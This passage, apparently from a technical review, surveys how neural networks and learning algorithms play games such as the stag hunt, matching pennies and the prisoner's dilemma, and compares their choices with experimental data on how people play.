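Two players who hunt hare are at an exact equilibrium with zero regret. A player with unlimited computing power would also choose hare against a hare hunter, so neither player's choice is boundedly rational by the usual definition. Network size does not seem to explain the choice of hare either. Halving or doubling the units per layer in Condorelli and Furlan's networks for 2×2 games changed their strategies by only about 1 percentage point on average.

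One objection is that fully rational players should be able to find the equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi and Selten's original theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance for this kind of reason. If each player knows that the other is rational and sees the same table, both have grounds to expect stag. On this view, a pair that plays hare falls short of full rationality, even though neither player can do better by switching alone.

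Choosing hare can also be a sensible response to not knowing what an unfamiliar partner will do. Choosing hare against a stag hunter gives a normalised regret of 0.25, while choosing stag against a hare hunter gives 0.75. A player who is less than 75% sure that the partner will choose stag should therefore choose hare, however well it can compute. Knowing how the partner was trained could change that decision.

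Changing the objective can make stag the safer choice. In the reward-sharing approach of *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Two stag hunters then get 8 each, two hare hunters get 6 each, and a mismatched pair gets 3 each. The losses from deviating become 5 for stag and 3 for hare, so stag is risk-dominant. Stag is the better choice whenever the other player hunts stag with probability above 3/8, and two players who start at random will move towards it.

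Tang and colleagues instead train several pairs on randomly altered payoffs and keep the pair that does best in the original game. For the range of payoffs they consider, each pair has at least a 40% chance of finding stag, so the chance that at least one of ten pairs finds it is more than 99%.

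## Networks and people compared

Game-playing networks seem to share several tendencies with people, including a preference for the safer equilibrium. Zizzo and Sgroi took such similarities as a sign that their networks were realistic models of how people learn, as did Spiliopoulos. If they are right, people and small networks may fall short of equilibrium for the same reason. But human play varies a great deal between experiments, and network play varies with the network's size and training, so a match can be easy to find.

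### How people play unfamiliar games

Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, had people play 3×3 games that were new to them. Zizzo and Sgroi report that the players made equilibrium choices 59.6% of the time on average.

In *On Players Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) had people play twelve symmetric 3×3 games and sorted them by how they seemed to expect others to play. According to Spiliopoulos's summary, 17.5% chose at random, 20.7% followed level 1 and 2.1% followed level 2. The largest group, 43.1%, expected to meet a mixture of random, level-1, level-2 and equilibrium players, and chose the best reply to that mixture. People in this group could find the equilibrium, and when they departed from it, they did so because they expected others to.

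Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, hid the payoffs on a computer screen and recorded which ones people looked up. These searches help identify a person's rule, because a level-1 player needs only their own payoffs, while a level-2 player also needs the opponent's. Spiliopoulos reports that 44.8% of the participants fitted level 1 best and 44.1% fitted level 2. Stahl and Wilson's level-2 share was only 2.1%, partly because the largest group in their classification often makes the same choices as a level-2 player.

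People chose the equilibrium action 89% of the time when finding it took one step of dominance reasoning, 66% when it took two and 15% when it took three. Level-1 and level-2 play would produce a decline like this. A level-1 player avoids dominated actions but ignores that the opponent will too. A level-2 player takes that into account but goes no further. No player in these games had more than four actions, so random choice would have been right at least 25% of the time. People did worse than that when three steps were needed, so they must have been following rules that led them to the wrong action rather than guessing.

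People also fail to act on their own expectations. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues guided participants through their reasoning before each choice in 3×3 games (*Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, 2019), but only just over half of the choices fitted the participants' stated values and beliefs.

### Matching scores

Zizzo and Sgroi's network gave the exact equilibrium answer in 60.0% of new games, close to the 59.6% for people. Zizzo and Sgroi acknowledge that the network's games were random, while the games people played were far from a random sample.

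The scoring is a bigger problem for the comparison. A person picks a row, but the network's 60% comes from the strictest scoring of its outputs. The loosest scoring, which is closer to how researchers score people, gives the network 80%. Longer training also raised the strict score.

The human score also depends on the games. Spiliopoulos cites an experiment by Pedro Rey-Biel in which people chose the equilibrium action 79.6% of the time in ten 3×3 games. Spiliopoulos's networks chose it about 79% of the time. Since both people and networks have scored about 60% in some cases and about 80% in others, a close match between one pair of scores is weak evidence that they play alike.

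Zizzo and Sgroi also found it striking that the rules that best described Costa-Gomes and colleagues' participants, level 1 and level 2, described their own network well too. But people were about equally divided between the two rules, whereas level 2 described the network much better than level 1. Level 2 also usually picks the equilibrium action, so a network that had partly learned the equilibrium would look like a level-2 player even if it didn't follow that rule.

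The table directly compares how results decline with extra steps of reasoning for people and for two kinds of network from Spiliopoulos's 3×3 experiments.

| Steps needed | People | Three-layer networks in the uniform population | Network with one layer of 20 units in the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, such as choosing one's own dominant action | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Two, such as replying to the opponent's dominant action | 66% | 82% | 65% |
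| Three | 15% | – | – |

The 20-unit network's results are very close to people's, but a researcher who can choose among ten network sizes and stop training at any point has a good chance of finding a network that matches two numbers. The people also played smaller games than the network did, with two actions for one player and two to four for the other.

### Rank correlations across five experiments

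Spiliopoulos also gave his networks 3×3 games from five human experiments. For each type of game, he calculated the rank correlation between how often people chose each action and the probability the networks gave it. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

Spiliopoulos tried different training lengths and payoff scales for each group of games, and each figure comes from the combination that fitted best. He did this because he did not know how much experience the networks needed to resemble adults, or how to convert the experiments' payoffs to the range used in training. The best training length ranged from 1,000 rounds to a million. Even within Stahl and Wilson's experiment, it was 5,000 rounds for games with only a mixed equilibrium, 10,000 for games with one pure equilibrium and 90,000 for games with three.

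He argues that people may have met some types of game more often in life than the networks did in training, so the right amount of experience could differ by type. That is reasonable, but fitting the model to each group separately will give a higher correlation than using settings fixed in advance.

The highest correlation, 0.886, probably comes from a single game. Spiliopoulos used only three games from that experiment and split them by type of equilibrium. The two correlations, 0.886 and 0.776, are possible values for comparisons of 6 and 12 probabilities, the numbers in one game and two games with three actions per player. Six numbers in random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.886 about one time in 60, even without choosing the best settings.

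### What survives longer training

The shared preference for risk-dominant equilibria is more robust. Spiliopoulos cites a 2004 study by Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl in which the risk-dominant equilibrium predicted people's behaviour in a set of 3×3 games 62% of the time, and the payoff-dominant one only 8%. Networks of every size he tested had the same preference, and so did Condorelli and Furlan's much larger ones, so the similarity doesn't depend on stopping the training at the right moment and isn't evidence that people and networks share a limitation.

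Small networks match people's success rates only for part of their training. Spiliopoulos's networks for 3×3 games were still improving when he stopped training them. In games with one pure equilibrium, both of Condorelli and Furlan's networks chose the equilibrium action 96% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% for individual people.

Spiliopoulos accepts that human play may correspond to far fewer than a million rounds. He suggests that people with less experience may rely more on level 1 and move to level 2 with more experience, as his networks did. He cites an experiment by Stahl and Haruvy in which people played 30 different symmetric 3×3 games and reasoned more deeply over time. Comparing how people and networks improve is a better test than comparing their scores at one moment. Still, any learner that adapts to level-1 opponents will tend towards level 2, so a shared sequence doesn't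 show that people learn by anything like gradient descent.

### Training a network on human choices

None of these networks were trained on human choices. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to predict what people would do, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*.

The comparison used 1,208 generated 2×2 games, each with at least one pure equilibrium. Counting each game once from each player's side gave 2,416 games. Online, 4,673 people played 20 games each, facing a new opponent every time and seeing no results until the end. They made 93,460 choices, or about 39 for each of the 2,416 games.

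The network takes the payoff table and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises the squared difference between that probability and the share of people who chose the action. In games not used for training, the network explained 92% of the variation in people's choices, according to Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper.

Zhu and colleagues then measured other models by their *completeness*, the share of the network's improvement over random choice that a model achieves. All the models below except the Nash equilibrium and the network alone include *risk aversion*, a preference for less uncertain payoffs.

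| Model of human choice | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noisy replies | 82% |
| Level 2 with noisy replies and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Level 1, with a network setting the noise for each game | 91% |
| Level 2, with networks setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with networks setting the mixture and both kinds of noise | 97% |
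| Neural network alone | 100% |

The 22% figure for Nash equilibrium measures only explained variation. By squared error, the equilibrium did worse than predicting a 50–50 split in every game, because a pure equilibrium predicts that everyone will choose the same action.

The network's accuracy is a sensible upper limit for the other models. Its average squared error was 0.0073. With only about 39 choices per game, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.004, so more than half of the network's error may be unpredictable from the payoff table.

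The combined models use the noisy-reply formula, in which λ sets how sharply a player responds to payoffs. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player expects 3 from hare and 2 from stag. Ignoring risk aversion, a model with λ fixed at 1 predicts hare with a probability of 73%, and it predicts the same probability whenever one action is better by 1. In a combined model, a network sets λ for each game from its payoff table. The probability of hare falls to 60% if λ is 0.4 and rises to 95% if λ is 3. The formula determines which action is better, and the network estimates how reliably people will choose it.

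Zhu and colleagues conclude that games differ more in how hard it is to choose a good reply than in how hard it is to predict the opponent. In the preprint's supplement, a level-2 model reached 94% when a network set only the player's own noise. It reached 74% when a network set only the beliefs about the opponent's noise, and 86% when nothing varied by game. A more flexible model should be able to do at least as well as the fixed one it contains, so the 74% suggests a problem in training or overfitting. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two abilities.

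### What makes a game hard for people

Zhu and colleagues used a regression to find out which games people play noisily. It related the player's own noise to 18 features of the payoff table, dropped those with little predictive value, and kept seven.

People's choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoffs in the table. They were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps, when the player's own payoffs varied more, and when there was a trade-off between the two actions, meaning that the better action depended on what the other player did. For example, choosing stag instead of hare gains 1 if the other player hunts stag but loses 3 if the other hunts hare.

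In the preprint, the feature with the largest weight is inequality, the player's highest payoff minus the opponent's. Together, the seven features explain only a third of the variation in noise between games.

Some of this may reflect the size of the payoffs more than difficulty. If people judge a gain relative to what is at stake, a 5-point advantage will influence them less in a game with payoffs up to 50 than in one with payoffs up to 10. The formula uses the absolute difference, so the fitted λ will be lower in the game with larger payoffs even if both games are equally easy. The regression also kept inequality, payoff variation and the player's highest payoff, which all tend to rise with the player's stakes.

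A second experiment supports the idea that difficulty matters too. Zhu and colleagues gave 500 new games to 1,008 other people and asked how sure they were of each choice. People tended to take longer and feel less certain in games with a higher predicted difficulty, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24.

### Predicting the next move

*Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019) predicted individual choices round by round. The data came from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura with 12 repeated 2×2 games, each with only a mixed equilibrium. People played for 200 rounds. After removing the first ten and last ten rounds, Kolumbus and Noti had 155,520 actions to predict. They tested the networks on each game after training them on the other 11.

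The best networks correctly predicted 79.5% of actions from both players' previous 20 moves, without any payoff information. Another type of network reached 74.5%, about the same as predicting that each player would repeat their last action. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from people's tendency to repeat actions, but the best networks also learned less obvious patterns that carried over to new games.

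Adding the payoffs to the networks' input improved predictions when the input included only a few previous moves, but not when it included more than 11. People's earlier moves already reflected the payoffs, so this result doesn't mean that people ignored them.

People's previous moves helped predict their next ones, but would not have if people had drawn their actions independently from fixed equilibrium probabilities. An opponent who played the best reply to the network's predictions would have earned 87.5% of what a player who knew every next move could earn, compared with 78.3% for someone who knew only how often people chose each action. These figures assume that people would have made the same moves against this stronger opponent, but they might have noticed and changed their play.

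### Limited networks and copied mistakes

A network trained on payoffs and a network trained on human choices can make the same mistake for different reasons. In the example game from the first section, a small network trained on payoffs might choose T, the level-1 action, because it has not learned to predict the column player's action. A network trained on human choices might predict T because many people chose it.

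More training or a larger size would help a network trained to find good replies find better ones, but it would only bring a network trained to predict people closer to human behaviour, including the mistakes. Spiliopoulos's networks almost always found a single pure equilibrium in 2×2 games. Zhu and colleagues' network has about 184,000 weights, over 30 times as many, so it is large enough to play those equilibria, but it is trained to predict people's choices, including when they don't play the equilibrium.

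A change of opponent would also affect the two networks differently. If the column player always chose R, further training on payoffs would lead the first network to choose D. The second would keep predicting T until researchers trained it on new choices by people who had faced this opponent.

A network can predict people's choices accurately without showing why they make them. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could earn at most 50 cents from their choices, so some may have put in little effort. Others may have expected their opponents to play badly, and choices and payoff tables alone are not enough to train a network to separate the two explanations. Offering more money, or telling people how their opponent will play, would help to distinguish lack of effort from reasonable doubt about how well the opponent will play.

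## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors played over and over

In Selten and Chmura's experiment, the moves of people who played one game 200 times showed patterns that a mixed equilibrium does not allow. Learning algorithms also have trouble with such games, even when the equilibrium is easy to compute. In matching pennies, the simplest example, each learner only has to learn one number, its probability of playing heads.

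Most of the theory concerns *tabular* learners, which store a separate probability or score for each action. A neural network computes its scores from shared weights, so a training step that changes one score usually changes the others. A proof about tabular learners therefore suggests what networks will do but does not guarantee it.

### Why two gradient learners go in circles

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the two match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time.

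Let x be the amount by which the row player's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the column player. The row player's average payoff is then 4xy and the column player's is −4xy. If both follow the slope of their own payoff in very small steps:

- x changes at the rate 4y
- y changes at the rate −4x

The row player's rate of change does not depend on x, so the row player keeps moving towards heads as long as the column player favours heads, even if it already chooses heads too often. It reverses only after the column player's probability of heads falls below one half.

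The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0, so the distance stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium. If they start with the row player at 70% heads and the column player at 50%, the column player drops to 30%, then the row player drops to 30%, then the column player rises to 70%, and so on.

Real learning algorithms take steps of a fixed size, and each step along a circle ends slightly outside it. With a learning rate of 0.01, one lap takes about 157 steps and leaves the players 13% further from equilibrium, and longer training moves them further still.

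This happens with more than one learning rule. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a large family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A learner of this kind adds up what each action would have earned so far, then picks the mixed strategy with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that discourages pure strategies. One choice of penalty gives Hedge, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total.

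In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof first shows that a cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, measured in the differences between the actions' total payoffs, so it cannot shrink to a single point. It then shows that a measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant, so the paths stay within a bounded region. For Hedge in matching pennies, with heads probabilities p and q, the constant is p(1 − p)q(1 − q). *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this constant to the energy of a physical system without friction.

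The result holds even if the players use different penalties, but it assumes tabular learners and continuous time. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* explains that play moves away from the equilibrium when steps have a fixed size.

### Average play and current play

Although the players never settle, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium. The row player's probability changes at the rate 4y, so the total of 4y over time equals the change in that probability, which cannot exceed 1. After a time t, the average of y is therefore at most 1/(4t) away from zero, and over a long run the column player chooses heads very close to half the time.

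A more general version of this argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over many rounds by always playing the best single action. If both players' average regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that their learners meet this condition while their strategies keep cycling forever.

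Outside zero-sum games, low hindsight regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such an equilibrium in which the players use only dominated actions. The guarantee is stronger for two players with two actions each. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) proved that two gradient learners in these games either reach a Nash equilibrium or earn average payoffs equal to those of one.

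A row player that currently chooses heads 70% of the time loses 0.4 per round to an opponent who notices, even if its long-run share of heads is one half. To avoid this loss, the learner has to draw each move from the average of all its past strategies. A table can store that average as a running total. Averaging a network's old weights does not produce it, because the strategy is not a linear function of the weights. The learner would have to store many old copies of the network and choose among them at random, or train another network to imitate them. Whether the current strategy converges therefore matters much more for networks than for tables.

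### Exploration brings play to rest somewhere else

Softmax exploration is one way to make current play settle. The learner keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × estimate), the noisy-reply formula from the first section. After each round, it moves every estimate part of the way towards that action's latest payoff, so old payoffs gradually lose influence.

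If the players' strategies stop changing, their estimates must equal the actions' actual average payoffs. Each player is then giving a noisy best reply to the other's real strategy, which is the definition of a quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea and proved that every such game has one when the errors follow this kind of formula.

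Play settles because exploration pulls both players towards choosing at random. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, with time measured in suitable units, x changes at the rate y − x/λ and y at the rate −x − y/λ. The terms y and −x, which made play circle the equilibrium, still have no net effect on the distance from it, but the new terms −x/λ and −y/λ shrink that distance at a rate of 1/λ.

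*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proved that play in zero-sum games, including networks of many players, converges exponentially fast to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every player explores. If some players don't explore, play keeps cycling in certain networks. The proof covers tabular learners that see exact average payoffs and learn in continuous time.

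In matching pennies, the pull towards random choice is also a pull towards the equilibrium. In a less symmetrical game, the two differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match, preferably on heads, and the column player wants to differ. If the column player chooses heads with probability q, the row player earns 4q on average from heads and 1 − q from tails. These are equal when q is 0.2. The column player is indifferent when the row player chooses heads half the time, so in the Nash equilibrium the row player chooses heads with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.2.

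With λ = 1, a quantal response equilibrium must solve two equations at once:

- p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 5q))
- q = 1 / (1 + exp(2p − 1))

The solution is about p = 0.72 and q = 0.39. When the column player chooses heads 39% of the time, the row player earns an average of 1.56 from heads and 0.61 from tails, and the formula converts that difference into a 72% chance of heads. The column player earns an average of 0.28 from heads and 0.72 from tails against this row player, which gives a 39% chance of heads.

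| λ | Row player's probability of heads | Column player's probability of heads | Maximum normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No noise (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

The row player's probability starts at the Nash value, moves away and then comes back, so a researcher who looked only at the row player would mistake random guessing for equilibrium play. Both players also earn more at λ = 1 than in the Nash equilibrium. The row player's average payoff rises from 0.80 to 1.30 because the two match on heads more often, and the column player's rises from 0.50 to 0.55 because they differ slightly more often.

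The payoffs in this game do not add up to zero, but Leonardos and colleagues' theorem still applies. Softmax choices stay the same if each player's payoffs are increased or decreased by amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. With the right amounts, twice the row player's payoff plus five times the column player's is always zero.

An agent that rests at 0.72 and 0.39 has finished learning, and neither more training nor a larger network would change those values. Only a higher λ would change them, but it would also weaken the friction and slow convergence. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows without limit.

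### Two networks that stalled near the equilibrium

In the 2002 dissertation *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, the physicist Richard Metzler tested neural networks on zero-sum games with many actions. Each network had M weights for every action. In each round, it received M random numbers, multiplied them by each action's weights and added up the products. It then chose the action whose total had the largest absolute value.

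The random numbers carried no information and served only to randomize the network's choices. The larger an action's weights were relative to those of the other actions, the more often the network chose it. With two actions, for example, the network would choose the one with weights three times as large about 80% of the time. After each round, the network strengthened the weights of actions that would have earned more than the one it chose and weakened those of actions that would have earned less.

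When two such networks played each other, their strategies usually came close to the equilibrium and then stopped improving. How close they came depended on M and on the learning rate. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave smaller fluctuations.

Metzler attributes the stall to a falling signal-to-noise ratio. As the opponent approaches its equilibrium strategy, the differences between the player's average payoffs from each action shrink towards zero, but the randomness of individual rounds does not. Metzler estimates that the number of rounds needed to tell two actions apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their average payoffs, so halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds.

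Each learning step is proportional to the learning rate divided by M, so a larger network changes its strategy more slowly and averages over more rounds. A small network with a lower learning rate should therefore do about as well as a large one. Metzler points out that the effect of M does not come from a limit on what small networks can represent, since a few random numbers with adjustable spreads could replace the whole network.

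Against *fictitious play*, a classic rule that always plays the best reply to the opponent's past action frequencies, only the network's average play approached the equilibrium. In a game with 20 actions per player, its current strategy still clearly differed from the equilibrium after a million rounds.

Metzler then replaced the random numbers with the opponent's past moves, expecting the networks to do better, but they did much worse. Both repeated the same moves for long stretches, and their strategies bore no resemblance to the equilibrium. The random numbers had been their only source of randomness, so without them the networks could not play mixed strategies.

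### Why softmax policy gradients adapt slowly

Modern networks usually produce their probabilities with a softmax and learn by *policy gradient*, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the average payoff. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues at DeepMind described a weakness in this method. It multiplies each change in an action's score by that action's probability, as the earlier formula for payoff maximisation does.

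This slows learning when an action has become rare. If the opponent changes strategy and an action the player uses 1% of the time becomes 1 point better than average, its score rises by only 0.01 times the learning rate. The less often a player uses an action, the longer it takes to return to it, although in a game with a mixed equilibrium every action eventually becomes worth playing again.

Hennes and colleagues compared Hedge with a softmax learner in matching pennies. Each learner won a round by matching an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge's total hindsight regret stayed constant regardless of the number of rounds, while the softmax learner's grew roughly with the square root of that number.

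They then gave the learner a third action that always loses 1. The softmax learner's regret now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even with the best learning rate for each game length. When the opponent switches to tails, a learner that nearly always plays heads earns almost −1 on average. The third action earns about the same, so the formula gives the learner almost no reason to avoid it, and the learner starts using it more often.

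Their remedy, Neural Replicator Dynamics, removes the probability from the formula:

change in an action's score = learning rate × (payoff of the action − player's average payoff)

A network applies the new rule by following the slope of the scores instead of the probabilities, which takes a one-line code change. For a tabular learner in a single game, the rule is identical to Hedge, so it still cycles in matching pennies and only its average play approaches equilibrium. For ordinary softmax learners, even average play is not guaranteed to approach equilibrium. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where winning with rock has a higher payoff, their average play did not reach the equilibrium, while the new rule's did.

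Those tests used tables rather than networks. Hennes and colleagues also trained networks with 128 hidden units, but on two simplified forms of poker and a card game with simultaneous bids. They reversed the payoffs partway through training, and the new rule came closer to equilibrium than policy gradient in all three games. Averaging networks is awkward, so they penalized predictable play to make the current strategy settle. The experiment is good evidence that networks benefit from faster adaptation, but it does not show how they would behave in matching pennies without the penalty.

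### What a player cannot learn from its own payoffs

All these learners use only their own payoffs and the behaviour they observe. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call such learning *uncoupled*, meaning that a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff table, but not on the other players' tables.

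Their theorem concerns games with a single Nash equilibrium and smooth, deterministic, continuous-time learning rules that depend on the past only through the current strategies. They call a rule Nash-convergent for a family of games if, in every game of the family, play reaches the equilibrium from any starting point and small disturbances near it die out exponentially. They proved that, for certain games, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for a family that contains the game and all the games close to it.

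One of their proofs uses a game with three players who have two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player's gain from differing is close to 1 but may vary a little. In equilibrium, player 1 must keep player 3 indifferent between its two actions, so the probability that player 1 gives each action depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 does not know.

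Suppose all the gains are exactly 1, so that everyone should play 50–50, but player 1 is at 51% while the others are at 50%. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, these strategies would be the equilibrium, and player 1 would have to stay put. Player 1 cannot tell the two games apart, so it has to stay put in both. It therefore has no tendency to correct its own deviation, and the other two players have no tendency to correct theirs.

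Small disturbances die out only if the players' tendencies to correct their own deviations add up to a positive number. Here they add up to zero, so at least some disturbances persist or grow. The sum is also zero for the circle in matching pennies, since the row player's rate of change does not depend on x.

The obstacle is missing information, so a more rational or more powerful learner of this type would face it too. Independent learners can still reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can converge in every two-player zero-sum game, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. The squared-regret remedy is consistent with the theorem because its steps shrink near the equilibrium and disturbances die out more slowly than exponentially.

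Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reliably find a pure equilibrium when one exists. For mixed equilibria, *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) lists rules that keep play near an equilibrium most of the time in every game, even if players see only their own payoffs. No rule with a finite memory can make players with only this information settle permanently near an equilibrium in every game. The rules that work search more or less by trial and error, so we can infer little from them about whether gradient descent would reach an equilibrium.

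Some mixed equilibria are harder to reach than others. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) relaxes the requirement that play return to the equilibrium and requires only that it stay nearby. Whether it does depends on whether all players could do better elsewhere. In the coordination game from the first section, tossing coins earns each player 5 and matching earns 10, so any small deviation grows until the players match. In matching pennies, one player can gain only at the other's expense, and play keeps circling the equilibrium.

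### Reaching equilibrium in current play

Since the theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, researchers have looked for learners whose current play converges in them. In *optimistic* learning, one such method, each player assumes that the opponent's latest change will continue. In matching pennies, the row player responds to y plus the most recent change in y, instead of y alone, which adds a small pull towards the centre. With a learning rate of 0.01, the players end each lap about 12% closer to equilibrium, whereas without optimism they end it 13% further away.

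Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that, with optimistic learning, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, on average, in a certain class of games. The class includes two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Without optimism, the learners move away from equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach. The results are for tabular learners that receive exact payoffs. Optimism is less reliable with noisy payoffs, because the latest change in payoffs may be mostly noise.

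Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, revived the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a rule from early game theory. It shifts probability towards every action that does better than the player's current average, including actions the player has stopped using. In matching pennies, if the payoff for heads is d higher than for tails, the probability p of heads rises at the rate (1 − p)² × d. The player therefore moves faster towards one half (0.36d at p = 0.4) than away from it (0.16d at p = 0.6), so each cycle around the equilibrium is smaller than the last, as with squared regret.

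With noisy payoffs, Zhang and Stella's proof guarantees only that play ends up within some distance of equilibrium, which depends on the amount of noise. The learner ignores actions that seem worse than average, so an error that makes an action look too good causes a step, while an equal error in the other direction may cause none. The errors therefore do not cancel out, even if the steps become tiny. The proof covers the tabular version of the method, but Zhang and Stella also built a neural network version, which adapted to changing payoffs faster than the leading regularised method.

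*Regularised* learning in this sense means subtracting a penalty from a player's payoff when the player moves away from a reference strategy. If the reference is random play, the result is the quantal response equilibrium. To reach a Nash equilibrium from there, the program makes the current strategy the new reference and starts again. In the lopsided game above, with λ = 1, the players' probabilities of choosing heads are 0.72 and 0.39 after the first stage, 0.78 and 0.27 after the second, and 0.76 and 0.18 after the third. In later stages, they spiral in towards 0.5 and 0.2.

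DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level, uses this method with neural networks at a much larger scale than any of the matrix-game experiments. The method requires choosing the strength of the penalty and how often to update the reference. Zhang and Stella argue that these choices become especially difficult when the payoffs change during training.

A network can also be trained to be a good learner. In *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025), Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on many variants of rock-paper-scissors. An earlier training objective treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed and could lead to cycling when both players used the network. Their new objective adds up, over every step, how much the players could gain by deviating, and accounts for how each player's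 choices affect what the other does next.

After the network trained on 32-step games, its average play came close to equilibrium considerably faster than that of standard algorithms. The network had learned from the whole two-player system instead of from one player's point of view. The improvement therefore came from the objective, and an independent learner would not have the same information during training.

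### The reference can choose the equilibrium

Some zero-sum games have many equilibria. If the row player in matching pennies also has a safe third action that always pays 0, it can play that action with any probability in equilibrium, provided it splits the rest equally between heads and tails. Regularised learning must end up at one of these equilibria, and the penalty favours the one closest to the reference. With a uniformly random reference, the row player uses each action a third of the time.

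Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, used this to choose the equilibrium in advance. In each of five small games, Leal set the initial reference to a particular equilibrium, then ran the usual updates. On average, the final probabilities were within 0.007 of those in the chosen equilibrium. Control runs confirmed that the reference, rather than the learner's starting strategy, determined the outcome. In optimistic learning, which has no reference, the starting strategy determines which equilibrium is reached.

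In one game, the requested probability was 0.32, but the method ended near 0.19, at a different equilibrium. With the original step sizes, some games did not converge. When the reference was fixed and was not an equilibrium, the players could still gain between 0.08 and 0.25 in total by deviating.

Leal used tables for the matrix games and tested networks, each with fewer than 800 weights, only on a simplified form of poker. An ordinary network followed the reference as closely as the table did, to within 0.03, while a network with an attention mechanism gave more variable results. In these tests, the reference mattered far more than the type of network.

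Leal notes that developers use a similar penalty when they train language models on human feedback, mainly to keep the model from changing too much. If the penalty also selects among equilibria there, two models with the same payoffs but different references could learn to play differently. In Leal's games, the choice of equilibrium affects payoffs only when the opponent makes mistakes, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game earn the same against optimal play.

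## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Independent learners usually settle on an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in matching pennies, where they circle one without settling on it. The equilibrium they reach in the prisoner's dilemma leaves both players badly off.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is therefore the dominant action, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would earn three times as much by cooperating.

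### How much patience cooperation needs

In a repeated game, a player can respond in later rounds to a defection. How much this matters depends on the *discount factor* δ, the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. δ can also stand for the probability of another round.

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating with such a player earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

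3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

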